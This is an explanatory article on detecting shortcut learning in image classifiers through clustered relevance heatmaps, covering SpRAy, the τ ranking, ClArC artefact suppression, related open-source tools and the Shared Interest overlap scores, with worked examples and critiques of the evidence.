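Suppose three heatmaps highlight a horse and three highlight a tag, and each map is linked to the other two of its kind. The graph is then two separate triangles. Every map has degree 2, so the Laplacian of one triangle has the rows (2, −1, −1), (−1, 2, −1) and (−1, −1, 2). Multiplying it by (1, 1, 1) gives zero, and multiplying it by (1, −1, 0) gives (3, −3, 0), so 0 and 3 are eigenvalues. The remaining eigenvalue is also 3. The whole graph therefore has eigenvalues 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, with one zero for each group.

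Real heatmaps rarely separate so cleanly. Suppose one horse map slightly resembles one tag map, and we add a link of weight 0.1 between them. Strictly speaking, there is now only one connected group, and only one eigenvalue is exactly zero. But the second is still very small:

| Links between the six maps | Eigenvalues of L | Groups suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate triangles | 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 2 |
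| Two triangles joined by a link of weight 0.1 | 0, 0.064, 3, 3, 3, 3.136 | 2 |
| Every map linked to every other with weight 1 | 0, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 1 |

An eigengap is the jump from one eigenvalue to the next. In the second row, the large gap comes after the second eigenvalue, so the graph still effectively has two groups. In the third row, it comes after the first, so there is no reason to divide the maps. The links in Lapuschkin and colleagues' graph have a weight of either 0 or 1, so a weight of 0.1 can't occur, but a few links between two large groups have much the same effect.

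The eigenvectors show which map belongs to which group. The eigenvector for the eigenvalue 0.064 has one entry per map, proportional to 1, 1, 0.94, −0.94, −1 and −1. The horse maps have positive entries and the tag maps have negative ones, and the entries for the two maps that share the weak link are slightly closer to zero. With more groups, SpRAy uses several eigenvectors, which give each map several coordinates. It then assigns each map to a cluster by applying a standard clustering method such as k-means to these coordinates.

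Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised Laplacian for their results, which divides each entry L_ij by the square root of d_i × d_j. The joined triangles then have the eigenvalues 0, 0.031, 1.45, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.52, and the large gap still comes after the second. Without normalisation, the eigenvalues grow with the number of links per map, and larger classes have more links per map because k depends on n. Normalised eigenvalues can be compared between classes of different sizes, so classes can be ranked by how suspicious they are.

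The eigenvalue gap is only a rule of thumb. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007), whose recommended settings Lapuschkin and colleagues followed, warns that the gap works well for very pronounced clusters but gives ambiguous answers in ambiguous cases. They also recreated one of its examples, using random points drawn around the values 2, 4, 6 and 8. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the four groups did not overlap and exactly four eigenvalues were zero. At 0.4, the gap after the fourth eigenvalue was still clear. At 0.8, the groups overlapped so much that no gap stood out, although the points still came from four sources.

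An optional last step is to plot the maps as points on a plane using t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding), which places similar maps close together where possible. This makes the groups easier to inspect. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the groups in these plots matched the cluster labels well. But they computed the t-SNE distances from the same matrix W, so the match is not independent evidence that the groups are real.

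### Four ways to recognise a horse

For the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps, the eigenvalues had clear gaps after the third and after the fourth. This leaves some doubt about whether there are three groups or four. Lapuschkin and colleagues chose four, looked at the images in each, and described them as follows:

- images in which the classifier detected a horse and rider;
- upright (portrait) images in which it detected the source tag;
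- images in which it detected wooden hurdles and other surroundings of a riding competition;
- wide (landscape) images in which it detected the source tag.

The same tag probably produced two clusters because of the pooling. In a landscape image of 480 by 360 pixels, each of the twenty columns is 24 pixels wide, so a tag 144 pixels wide covers six columns. In a portrait image of 360 by 480 pixels, each column is 18 pixels wide, so the same tag covers eight. If so, the number of clusters partly reflects the format of the photographs, and four clusters do not necessarily mean four different strategies.

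Lapuschkin and colleagues also clustered the photographs, reduced to the same 20 by 20 grid. The largest gap between eigenvalues came after the first, which suggests a single group. When they divided the photographs into clusters anyway, the clusters reflected the colours and layout of the scenes. The tag takes up so little of a photograph that it hardly affects which photographs look similar, but it can be the brightest spot on the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps.

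The network's heatmaps also formed a single group, even though they came from the same horse images. The tag clusters appeared only for the model that uses the tag. If they were simply a result of the photographs or the clustering procedure, they should have appeared for both models.

Heatmaps sometimes form fewer groups than the raw data. Lapuschkin and colleagues also applied SpRAy to recordings of networks playing the Atari games Breakout and Video Pinball. The video frames formed many small clusters, mostly because the picture changed during the game, while the heatmaps formed a few large ones that matched phases of play. In Breakout, one of these contained moments from the late stage, when the ball was bouncing above the wall of bricks. In both the photographs and the games, the heatmaps left out much of the variation that had no effect on the model's decisions. An analyst who clusters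 both the raw data and the heatmaps can see which groups come from the data and which from the model. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) describes doing this with brain scans and then computing a mean heatmap for each group.

The hurdles show why it helps to look at heatmaps as well as error rates. Both models detected a larger share of the horses in pictures with hurdles, but the heatmaps suggest that only the Fisher vector classifier relied on the hurdles. Its heatmaps highlighted them, while the network's highlighted the horse and the rider's knees. The network may have done better on these pictures because of the horses' shape. Horses photographed from the front in mid-jump have tall, narrow outlines, and the network detected every horse in the group with the tallest and narrowest boxes. The evidence that the Fisher vector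 classifier relied on hurdles is weaker than the evidence for the tag, because Lapuschkin and colleagues report no test in which they removed a hurdle from a picture.

### The padding around aeroplanes

The horse result was a rediscovery, because the researchers had already found the tag by reading individual heatmaps in an earlier study, *Analyzing Classifiers*, released as a preprint in December 2015. They knew the tag was there when they examined the clusters for the SpRAy study, which appeared in March 2019. The result shows that SpRAy can separate out a known shortcut, but not that a team without this knowledge would have recognised it.

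The aeroplanes are better evidence, because the researchers had missed the shortcut there when they read the maps by hand. SpRAy found large gaps between several of the smallest eigenvalues for the network's aeroplane heatmaps, a sign that it used distinct strategies. One small cluster contained planes against a blue sky, and their heatmaps were bright along the top and bottom edges of the picture.

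The researchers added these edges when they made the photographs square, because the network accepts only square images. They shrank each photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side, filled the missing space by repeating the pixels at its border, and then cut out the central 227 by 227 pixels. For a landscape photograph with sides in the ratio 4:3, about 15% of the resulting image is padding. When the photograph shows an aeroplane in the sky, the padding forms smooth blue strips at the top and bottom of the image, which the network had learned to treat as evidence for an aeroplane.

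The bounding-box ratio did not reveal the network's use of padding. The network's ratio for aeroplanes is 0.09, the lowest of the twenty classes. Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that the network uses the padding consistently but does not mainly depend on it. A weak secondary cue like this is easy to overlook on a single map because the plane itself is much brighter.

To confirm the finding, they made the images square in five other ways and compared the network's aeroplane scores with those for the original padding. They filled the space with a mirror image of the photograph, sky blue, a single random colour or random noise, or they cropped the photograph to a square. Each alternative lowered the average score on aeroplane images. Random noise lowered it the most and removed the bright edges from the heatmaps, while leaving the centre almost unchanged. Sky blue lowered it much less than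 a random colour did, and raised the score slightly in two of the examples.

Sky blue and random colours are both uniform and differ only in colour, so comparing them isolates the effect of colour better than cropping or noise does. Cropping also enlarges the plane, and noise is unlike anything in ordinary photographs, so either could lower the score for reasons unrelated to blue strips.

The researchers then repeated the test on images without aeroplanes. Padding with a suitable uniform colour raised the aeroplane score, while mirroring, cropping and noise lowered it. On average, padding had a larger effect on about 3,800 landscape images, which need it at the top and bottom, than on about 900 portrait images, which need it at the sides. This fits the heatmaps. It also makes sense for photographs of planes, because someone who points a camera at the sky leaves out the rooftops and trees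 below but may still capture something at the sides.

This check is more thorough than the one for the tag because it covers thousands of images and tests the cue both where it belongs and where it doesn't. However, it measures changes in the score, which may not change the network's answer. Lapuschkin and colleagues expect that such a model might often report planes when a camera points at an empty sky, but they did not test this.

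### What the analyst has to decide

SpRAy users have to make several choices, the first being how coarsely to pool the heatmaps. A coarse grid reduces the effect of small shifts in position but may merge a small artefact with whatever is next to it. Lapuschkin and colleagues got the same qualitative results with grids of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 50 by 50 cells. The shortcut must still be in roughly the same place in each image, since SpRAy compares the maps cell by cell.

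The number of neighbours, k, limits how small a separate group can be. Each map is linked to at least k others, so a completely separate group needs at least k + 1 members. With k = 6, that is seven maps, or 2.3% of a class of 300. The horse tag was well above this limit because it appeared in a fifth of the images, which would be 60 in a class of that size. An artefact in three of the 300 would be below it, and each of its maps would have at least four links to maps without the artefact. A smaller k allows smaller groups, but it can also split the graph into meaningless pieces. Lapuschkin and colleagues tried replacing the link weights of 1 with the distances between neighbouring maps, and this changed the eigenvalues only slightly.

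The analyst also has to choose the number of clusters. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), which develops SpRAy further, calls this a critical decision. The horse maps could be divided into three or four groups, and in less clear cases the eigenvalues may not help with the choice. The t-SNE settings affect only the plot, not the cluster labels. Lapuschkin and colleagues set the perplexity, which controls roughly how many neighbours t-SNE considers for each point, to 7, and they note that small changes make little difference.

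The eigengap can also miss a shortcut that the model uses throughout a class, because the maps all look alike and form a single group. The Fisher vector classifier recognised aeroplanes partly by plain background in the upper half of the image, especially at the top left. Lapuschkin and colleagues saw this when they looked closely at the t-SNE plot, but it was less apparent from the eigenvalues. A mean heatmap works better in such a case, so it makes sense to compute one for the whole class as well as for each cluster.

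Only the grouping step of SpRAy is automatic, although Lapuschkin and colleagues write that it summarises a classifier's strategies "without any human interaction". The program returns cluster labels, and a person has to look at the images in a cluster and work out what they have in common. For the horses, this meant noticing a few small letters at the edge of the photographs. For the aeroplanes, it also required knowing how the images had been prepared, because the blue strips could otherwise be mistaken for sky. The person must then judge whether the feature is legitimate. A hurdle is a sign that a horse may be nearby, but a classifier that relies on it may miss a horse in a stable.

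With SpRAy, an analyst can look at a few heatmaps from each cluster and skip most of the others. Lapuschkin and colleagues report that the analysis takes seconds once the heatmaps exist. How well this works on unfamiliar data is less certain. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, report that SpRAy performs poorly when the features are complex or when one group is much smaller than the others.

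## Ranking ImageNet classes by how sharply their heatmaps cluster

SpRAy produces an eigenvalue plot for each class, and a person has to read it. Lapuschkin and colleagues could do this for PASCAL's twenty classes, but ImageNet has 1,000, and even the plot for horses could be read as showing either three or four groups. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Christopher Anders, Leander Weber and their co-workers replaced the plot with one number per class, τ (tau), which measures how sharply the class's heatmaps separate into clusters. An analyst sorts the classes by τ and inspects those with the highest values first. The team released the work as a preprint in 2019, revised it in 2020 and published it in a journal in 2022.

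### One number per class

As in the original SpRAy, the eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian give each heatmap its coordinates in a spectral embedding. The original used this embedding only to assign cluster labels, but the extended version also uses it to make the plots, so the groups on a plot correspond closely to the labels.

To score a clustering, the team used Fisher discriminant analysis, a statistical method that finds the direction along which labelled groups are easiest to tell apart. It compares the scatter within the clusters with the scatter between them. If μ_k is the mean of cluster k and μ is the mean of all the points, then in one dimension

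S_w = sum over all clusters k and all points x in k of (x − μ_k)²

S_b = sum over all clusters k of (μ_k − μ)²

and the separability is S_b / S_w.

Suppose four heatmaps have the coordinates 0, 1, 9 and 10, and we split them in the middle. The cluster means are 0.5 and 9.5 and the overall mean is 5, so S_b = 4.5² + 4.5² = 40.5. Each point is 0.5 away from its cluster mean, so S_w = 4 × 0.25 = 1, and the separability is 40.5. If the coordinates are instead 0, 1, 2 and 3, the cluster means are 0.5 and 2.5 and the overall mean is 1.5. S_w is still 1, but S_b is 1² + 1² = 2, so the separability is 2. A clustering program set to find two clusters will split any set of points, and the low score suggests that this second split is fairly arbitrary.

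With several coordinates, S_w and S_b become matrices, and the method finds the direction w that maximizes wᵀS_b w / wᵀS_w w. Two groups that overlap on one eigenvector can therefore still get a high score if another eigenvector separates them.

Scoring a single clustering would bring back the problem of choosing the number of clusters. The team therefore computed the separability R for several clusterings of the same heatmaps and took the mean:

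τ = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_m) / m

In the example, splitting off the first point as a third cluster gives a score of 122.5 for the points 0, 1, 9 and 10, and 7 for the points 0, 1, 2 and 3. Averaged over the two clusterings, τ is 81.5 for the first set and 4.5 for the second. Both sets score higher with three clusters than with two, so τ is comparable between classes only if every class uses the same set of clusterings.

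This definition of S_b also favours rare artefacts because it counts every cluster once, whereas textbooks usually weight each cluster by its size. Suppose 98 of 100 heatmaps are at about 0 and two are at about 10. The overall mean is then 0.2, and S_b is 0.2² + 9.8² ≈ 96, compared with 50 if the heatmaps were split evenly between the two positions. With the usual weights, the even split would score far higher, at about 2,500 compared with 196. However, the two unusual heatmaps must still be separated from the rest in the embedding, which is unlikely if most of their nearest neighbours in the graph belong to the other group.

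The calculation does not take into account what the pictures show. The points 0, 1, 9 and 10 score 40.5 whether the two groups are horses with and without a source tag or horses seen from the front and from the side. A difference in pose is harmless, but it moves the bright regions of the heatmaps and can separate them as well as an artefact can. τ therefore ranks the classes for inspection but does not test whether a cluster reveals a shortcut.

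### Planted colours and planted patches

The team first tested τ on shortcuts they had planted. They made ten versions of MNIST, a collection of white handwritten digits on black backgrounds. In each version, they coloured about 20% of the images of one digit and left the rest unchanged. They then trained a small network on each version. To test whether a network relied on the colour, they coloured every image in the validation set. The networks recognised 98 to 99% of the white digits. A network that relied entirely on the colour would give every coloured digit the same label and be right only about 10% of the time.

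For each affected digit, the team linked every heatmap to its four nearest neighbours, kept two eigenvectors and divided the heatmaps into two clusters. They left the three colour channels separate because summing them, as people often do for display, would have discarded the information that mattered.

τ was high for the digits 0, 1, 3, 6, 7 and 9. In five of these six cases the network's accuracy on coloured images was below 30%, so the high score correctly indicated a shortcut. The exception was 1, where the heatmaps separated well but the colour misled the network comparatively little. The networks for 2 and 4 had learned the colour barely or not at all, and their heatmaps did not split clearly. The most worrying result was for 8. That network often mistook coloured digits for an 8, yet τ was close to zero. The method thus missed a shortcut that affected a fifth of the class, even though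 the team had set the number of clusters to the right value in advance.

In another experiment, the team compared such shortcuts with backdoors. A backdoor is a trigger that an attacker adds to training images while changing their labels, so that the trained model gives the attacker's chosen label whenever the trigger appears. The team used a patch of 3 by 3 pixels on images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They created the shortcut by adding the patch to 25% of the aeroplane images, and the backdoor by adding it to 10% of all the images and relabelling those as aeroplanes.

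They then applied Spectral Signature, a backdoor detector that Brandon Tran and colleagues had proposed in 2018. It examines the activations inside the network for all images with the same label. If a_i is the list of activations for image i, ā is their mean, and v is the direction in which they vary most, the image's outlier score is

((a_i − ā) · v)²

The detector perfectly ranked the images with the backdoor (AUC 1.0), but its ranking for the shortcut was close to random (AUC barely above 0.5).

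The backdoored images were relabelled photographs of other things, such as frogs, that had only the patch in common with the aeroplanes, while the patched images in the other case were real aeroplanes. The backdoor also affected many more images. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so if the team drew evenly from all ten classes, about 4,500 pictures of other things ended up among the aeroplanes. Given these differences, it is unsurprising that the main direction of variation separated the relabelled images from the real aeroplanes.

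The experiment is good evidence that a backdoor detector can fail on an ordinary shortcut, but it doesn't show that heatmaps would have done better. The team did not report whether they ran SpRAy on the CIFAR-10 images, or whether the network trained on the shortcut relied on the patch. That network's accuracy on unaltered images was only 49.1%, and if it ignored the patch, there was no shortcut to detect.

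### The classes at the top of the list

For ImageNet, the team analysed VGG-16, a widely used network already trained on the 1,000 classes. The laptop class had a strikingly high τ because of a large cluster of nearly identical pictures. Each picture showed the lid of the same computer-generated laptop, from the same angle and on a white background, with a different design printed on it.

To check the ranking, the team looked for likely artefacts in the 20 classes with the highest τ, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. Within the top 20, classes with an artefact tended to have a higher τ than classes without one. Within each of the other two sets, artefacts were sporadic, and τ was little better than chance at distinguishing the classes that had them. The team concluded that a high τ is an excellent indicator of Clever Hans behaviour, but that a low one does not rule it out.

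"Excellent" may be too strong for what they measured. They used their own understanding of the images and class descriptions to decide what counted as an artefact, and they acknowledge that this was subjective. They do not report hiding the scores from whoever made these decisions, so a high score could have led someone to look harder. The AUC within the top 20 is also a slightly odd measure, because an analyst with time for 20 classes cares much less about their order than about how many artefacts they contain compared with 20 random classes. The team remarks that artefacts were sporadic elsewhere, which suggests that the ranking does help analysts find them, but it did not give counts.

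A low τ can also mean that the shortcut is present throughout the class, a weakness that τ shares with the eigengap.

To find which cluster was responsible for a class's high τ, the team left out one cluster at a time and recomputed the score. The cluster whose removal lowered τ the most contributed the most to it. For laptops, this was the cluster of computer-generated lids, and for mountain bikes, it was a set of pictures with a distinctive grey border and a watermark.

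The shortcut in the swimming trunks class was harder to find. The team divided the class into 32 clusters, and the two that contributed most contained good pictures of swimming trunks with no apparent artefact. The pictures in the third cluster all showed men's bare upper bodies, which often appear with swimming trunks but should not be enough to identify them. An analyst who looked at only the top cluster would have missed this shortcut.

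The team also clustered the relevance that LRP assigns to the network's intermediate layers, as well as the heatmaps of the input pixels. Laptops and mountain bikes had their highest τ at the input, where the lid and the border occupy the same pixels each time. Swimming trunks had their highest τ at an intermediate layer, and upper bodies vary in position and pose. Three classes are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because later layers respond more to what is in a picture than to exactly where it is.

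The team cautioned with these results that the size of τ might differ between the three classes, so τ could only be compared within each class. This casts doubt on using τ to rank a thousand classes, which requires comparing it between classes. The check on the top 20 classes is some evidence that the ranking is still informative.

### Suppressing an artefact to check the diagnosis

The team tested whether VGG-16 depended on the artefacts by changing the images or the network and measuring the effect on the output. Their methods, called Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), start from two sets of images from the same class, one with the artefact and one without, which the SpRAy clusters can supply. A watermark can be modelled as the pixels to paste in. For something like an upper body, the team trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart by the activations in one layer of the network.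 The classifier's weights form a direction v, called a concept activation vector, that represents the artefact.

The augmentation method adds the artefact to images from other classes and continues training, so that the artefact no longer predicts the label. The projection method needs no further training of the network. It inserts a step after the chosen layer that replaces the activations x with

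h(x) = x − v(vᵀx) + v(vᵀz)

where v has length 1 and z is the average of the activations for images without the artefact. Suppose a layer has two neurons, v = (1, 0), z = (2, 5) and x = (9, 4). The result is (2, 4). The first number, which encodes the artefact, goes back to its ordinary value, and the second doesn't change.

In the pixel version of the test, the team pasted each artefact onto every validation image from 100 ImageNet classes. They compared networks treated with the augmentation method to control networks given the same amount of extra training on unaltered images.

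| Class and artefact | Effect of pasting it onto all images | Benefit of augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw puzzle: outlines of pieces | Accuracy collapsed | Large, back to about 50% |
| Carton: Chinese characters across the centre | Accuracy fell | Clear |
| Stole: head of a mannequin | Accuracy fell | Slight |
| Carton: watermark at the bottom right | Weak | None visible |
| Stole: rounded corners of the picture | Weak | None visible |
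| Garbage truck: watermark at the bottom left | Weak | Very slight at best |

The watermark on the garbage truck images was bright on the heatmaps and formed its own cluster, well away from the other pictures in the class. Yet pasting it onto other images hardly affected accuracy, which the team called somewhat surprising. The network may use the watermark only as a minor cue that cannot outweigh a clearly visible dog or teapot. Kauffmann and colleagues found a larger effect when they pasted a logo onto truck images, but they tested a different model, and all their images showed trucks, so a minor cue was more likely to change the answer.

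For the jigsaw puzzles, the network clearly depended on the outlines of the pieces, but it is debatable whether these are a shortcut, since they distinguish a jigsaw puzzle of a panda from a photograph of one. After the extra training, the network relied less on the outlines and more on the panda's head. The team counted this as a success, though someone who wants to recognise jigsaw puzzles might disagree.

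Augmentation did not visibly reduce accuracy on the original validation images compared with the control networks. Its main drawback is that each artefact requires ten more rounds of training. Adding the artefact as a direction in the activations instead of as pixels had larger benefits. At the best layer for each of four artefacts, accuracy with the artefact added was almost as high as without it.

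That second test is somewhat circular because the team used the same direction v to add the artefact and to train the network to ignore it. A good result shows that the network has become insensitive to v, but v may not represent the artefact well. For ocarinas, a kind of flute, the numbers looked good, but heatmaps showed that the network still used parts of the coloured pattern it was supposed to ignore.

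The projection method has the same weakness but takes much less computation. In one test, the team added the direction for the mannequin head to the activations of images from all 100 classes. Scores were scaled so that each image's largest score had a magnitude of 1. The average score of the correct class fell from 0.91 to 0.48, while the score for "stole" rose from 0.11 to 0.53. With the projection in place, the scores were 0.87 and 0.11, almost the same as the originals. On unaltered images, the projection changed the average scores by no more than 0.03. The team did not expect the network to generalise better, because it does not learn anything better to replace the artefact. They recommend the projection mainly for estimating how well a model performs without the shortcut.

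### Shirt collars in photographs of faces

Besides skin lesions, the team applied the projection method to Adience, a benchmark of everyday face photographs. They trained VGG-16 to classify the faces as male or female, and it reached 94.02% accuracy. Shirt collars are common in photographs labelled male and rare in those labelled female, so a network that relies on them may misclassify a woman because she is wearing a shirt. The experiment tests how well the method suppresses this known shortcut. It doesn't show whether τ would have found the shortcut, because the team selected the examples with and without collars by hand and reported no τ ranking for this dataset.

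Adding the collar direction at a late layer raised the average probability of "male" from 0.51 to 0.94. The projection then lowered it to 0.40, below its original value. Either the network had relied heavily on real collars in the photographs and the projection removed their influence too, or the direction also encoded legitimate features that tend to appear with collars. The heatmaps partly support the second explanation, because the projection also reduced the relevance of uncovered ears, although these may be a shortcut themselves.

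| Photographs labelled | Errors that the projection corrected | Correct answers that it made wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 8.4% | 0.4% |
| Female | 3.1% | 0.9% |

The projection corrected a larger share of the wrong answers than the share of correct answers it turned wrong, but there were far more correct answers, so overall accuracy fell. If both groups were the same size and had the same error rate, the loss would be about 0.3 percentage points.

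A network that stops using collars should lose a little accuracy on the test photographs, because they contain the same link between collars and gender as the training photographs. But a clumsy change to the network would also lower accuracy, and the accuracy figure can't distinguish between the two. The heatmaps suggest that both happened. On photographs of men with collars, relevance shifted from the collar to the face. On photographs of women, the results were less reliable. The projection did not always reduce the relevance of a collar and sometimes increased it, and the collar classifier mistook a pearl necklace and a certain shape of long hair for collars. The classifier had been trained only on photographs of men, because there were too few of women with collars.

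### Zennit, CoRelAy and ViRelAy

*Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) describes three open-source programs that implement the methods in this line of research. Zennit computes the heatmaps, CoRelAy clusters them, and ViRelAy displays the results.

Zennit works with networks written in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library. During PyTorch's backward pass, which normally computes gradients, Zennit temporarily replaces the gradients with relevance scores. Zennit is designed mainly for LRP, whose recommended formulas differ from layer to layer. Users can assign a formula to each type of layer or use a ready-made combination. Zennit can also temporarily rewrite parts of a network, for example by merging two consecutive layers into one. This is necessary because LRP can give different heatmaps for two networks that compute the same function but divide it into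 layers differently. Anyone who compares τ between networks should therefore prepare both in the same way.

CoRelAy chains the later steps, such as building the neighbour graph, computing eigenvectors and clustering. It can store the result of each step on disk, so an analyst can try another number of clusters without recomputing the eigenvectors.

ViRelAy runs in a web browser and shows each heatmap as a point on a plane, coloured by cluster. Users can select points to see the corresponding images, their heatmaps or an overlay of both. They can also save a selection or share it as a link, which makes it easier for a colleague to check whether the images in a cluster really have something in common.

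An earlier version of the article, *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2021), demonstrated the programs on the PASCAL horses. The points for birds formed one fairly even cloud, while those for horses included several small, separate clusters of pictures with the copyright tag. According to Anders and colleagues, each cluster had a different version of the tag, whereas Lapuschkin and colleagues had described their two tag clusters as portrait and landscape pictures. Like the original SpRAy result for horses, this was a rediscovery of a known shortcut, so it is weak evidence of how often the programs would lead someone to an unknown one.

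*PLOS ONE* published the article in January 2026, and it refers readers to the documentation for Zennit 1.0.0. ViRelAy is free under the AGPL licence, but its user base appears to be small. The software index page *virelay* on Ecosyste.ms lists eight releases and 44 downloads in a month from the main Python package repository. ViRelAy supports only image data so far, and each heatmap must have the same shape as its image.

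## Sorting skin-lesion heatmaps by their overlap with the lesion

A high τ indicates that a class's heatmaps form distinct groups, but a person still has to judge whether a group reveals a shortcut or only a different pose. In some datasets, people have marked the part of each image that matters, and a program can use these marks to make some of these judgments. Collections of skin photographs, for example, may include an outline of each lesion. If the bright parts of a heatmap lie entirely outside the outline, the model may have classified the photograph without using the lesion.

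Boggust and colleagues built their tool, Shared Interest, around this comparison. It calculates three overlap scores for each decision, and the analyst sorts and filters the images by them. Each image keeps its own scores, so a suspicious minority isn't hidden in an average, as it could be with the outside-to-inside relevance ratio that Lapuschkin and colleagues averaged over whole classes.

### Three scores for each heatmap

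Let G be the set of pixels in the annotated region and S the set of salient pixels, meaning those with attributions high enough to count as important. The scores are

intersection over union (IoU) = |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|

ground-truth coverage = |G ∩ S| / |G|

saliency coverage = |G ∩ S| / |S|

G ∩ S contains the pixels in both sets, G ∪ S contains the pixels in at least one, and the vertical bars stand for the number of pixels in a set. Ground-truth coverage is the share of the lesion's pixels that are salient. Saliency coverage is the share of the salient pixels that lie on the lesion. All three scores run from 0 to 1.

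| Case | IoU | Ground-truth coverage | Saliency coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion of 4,000 pixels, with 1,000 salient pixels, all inside it | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Salient pixels only on a patch beside the lesion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lesion of 500 pixels, entirely inside an area of 5,000 salient pixels | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

According to these heatmaps, the model used a quarter of the large lesion and nothing else, but it used the whole small lesion and a lot of skin around it. Only the middle row suggests that it ignored the lesion.

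The IoU is low in every row, so it can't distinguish these cases by itself. It also adds no information to the other two scores, because whenever the two sets overlap,

1 / IoU = 1 / (ground-truth coverage) + 1 / (saliency coverage) − 1

For the small lesion, this gives 1/1 + 1/0.1 − 1 = 10, so the IoU is 0.1. The IoU is still convenient for finding good matches, since it is close to 1 only if both other scores are.

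### Eight patterns

Boggust and colleagues combined the scores with whether the prediction was correct, which gave them eight patterns:

| Scores | What the heatmap suggests | Name if the prediction is correct | Name if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| High IoU | The model used the annotated region | Human aligned | Confuser |
| High saliency coverage, low ground-truth coverage | It used only part of the region | Sufficient subset | Insufficient subset |
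| Low IoU | It used mostly other things | Sufficient context | Distractor |
| High ground-truth coverage, low saliency coverage | It used the region and its surroundings | Context dependent | Context confusion |

They found the patterns by sorting images and texts by score and looking for recurring cases, then checked that the same cases appeared with other datasets and models. In their ImageNet examples, a network recognised a tractor by its tyre (sufficient subset), a snowmobile by a helmet (sufficient context) and a streetcar by the car together with the tracks (context dependent). It labelled a picture of a moped "church" because there was a church in the background (distractor). One of the confusers was a moped that the network called a motor scooter, a mistake due more to ImageNet's labels than to the network.

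Sufficient context is the most useful pattern for finding shortcuts, which are mostly hidden among the correct answers. Filtering for low IoU alone is too broad, because it would return all three cases in the first table. To isolate the patch beside the lesion, the analyst also has to require that the other two scores are close to zero.

This stricter filter can miss images in which the model relies on an artefact. Suppose the model relies on 800 pixels of a 4,000-pixel lesion and on 800 pixels of a sticking plaster beside it. Ground-truth coverage is then 0.2 and saliency coverage 0.5, so the image doesn't pass the filter, although half of the salient area is on the plaster.

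A shortcut inside the annotated region is even harder to find. In another ImageNet example, two whippets sat in a shopping cart. The label was "shopping cart", but the network predicted "whippet" because of the dogs' faces. The faces were inside the cart's bounding box, so saliency coverage was high even though the salient pixels belonged to the wrong object. Similarly, hairs that cross a mole in a skin photograph are inside its outline, so a model that relied only on those hairs would have a saliency coverage of 1.

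### A dermatologist looks at a melanoma model

For their medical example, Boggust and colleagues used photographs from a 2016 challenge run by the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), each with a lesion outline and a label of malignant or benign. They trained a ResNet50, a common image network with 50 layers, to predict the label. The challenge's test set wasn't public, so they tested the network on the validation set, where it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.822. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on malignant lesions and its accuracy on benign ones, so guessing gives 0.5.

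To get the salient pixels, they ran LIME with 1,000 altered copies of each photograph and kept the five regions that most strongly supported the model's prediction. They then spent 30 minutes exploring the results with one dermatologist, showing examples of each pattern, asking open questions, and letting the dermatologist decide what to look at more closely.

The dermatologist began to trust the model after seeing it recognise malignant lesions from the lesions themselves. Images in which it had used only part of a lesion caused some concern, especially when the unused part had signs of cancer. The dermatologist then saw the sufficient context and distractor images, in which the model had relied on skin at the edge of the picture or on artefacts. A few of these would have been acceptable, but there were so many that the dermatologist concluded, "I would discard the model."

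Some of the artefacts occurred only in benign images, and the model used them to predict "benign" correctly. Boggust and colleagues point out that such a model would not work in a clinic where the same artefacts may appear beside a melanoma.

This diagnosis is plausible, but Boggust and colleagues report no intervention test. LIME does grey out regions of the image, so its weights partly reflect what happens when an artefact is missing. But the researchers always kept the five strongest supporting regions, however weak these were, so an artefact could be among the five even if greying it out only lowered the probability of "benign" from 0.95 to 0.93. The name "sufficient context" is also stronger than the scores justify, since nobody tested whether the artefact was enough to produce the prediction without the lesion.

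Another possible reason for low overlap in benign images is that a model calls a lesion benign mainly because it finds no sign of cancer. The regions that most strongly support "benign" could then be ordinary skin, because every part of the lesion looks slightly more suspicious than skin. This would explain some of the images in which the model seemed to rely on the edge of the picture, but not a preference for artefacts over plain skin. Looking at malignant predictions separately would help, because a model should find positive evidence of melanoma in the lesion.

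The session is also weak evidence about the tool. It had one participant and no comparison group, so it can't show that dermatologists make better decisions with sorted images than with unsorted ones. The dermatologist judged only one model, so the session can't show that the tool would have led them to keep a sound one. Boggust and colleagues write that the number of suspicious images was decisive, but they don't give the number. Because they presented the images pattern by pattern, the dermatologist saw the suspicious ones together, which may have made them seem more common than they were.

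### Skin outside the outline

In the context-dependent images, the model had used both the lesion and the skin around it, which counts as a departure from human reasoning under the scores. The dermatologist found these images especially interesting and thought the skin outside the outlines could matter, because cancerous cells can lie beyond the pigmented area. The model might be using changes in the skin that doctors don't notice.

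The model might equally be using a difference in lighting. The overlap scores can't be used to tell, because they treat all pixels outside the outline alike. An analyst could widen the outline by a margin, but the margin may include artefacts. For a round lesion with a radius of 36 pixels, or about 4,100 pixels in area, a 10-pixel margin adds about 2,600 pixels, which may well include a plaster or ruler close to the lesion.

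Boggust and colleagues acknowledge that annotators usually mark the object named by the label, while people may need to see less or more than that to recognise it. People can recognise a dog from its face alone, but they can recognise a round black object as a hockey puck only if the picture also shows a player or a rink. Boggust and colleagues expect the scores to become more precise as researchers collect annotations that reflect how people decide. For skin lesions, that would mean asking dermatologists to mark everything they consider relevant, which takes more expertise than tracing a border.

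### How the threshold and the size of the lesion affect the scores

Most attribution methods give every pixel a number, and the analyst has to choose how high the number must be for a pixel to count as salient. This choice can decide which pattern an image falls into. Suppose a lesion has 1,000 pixels with an attribution of 0.9 and 3,000 with 0.5, and that 4,000 pixels of the surrounding skin have 0.3:

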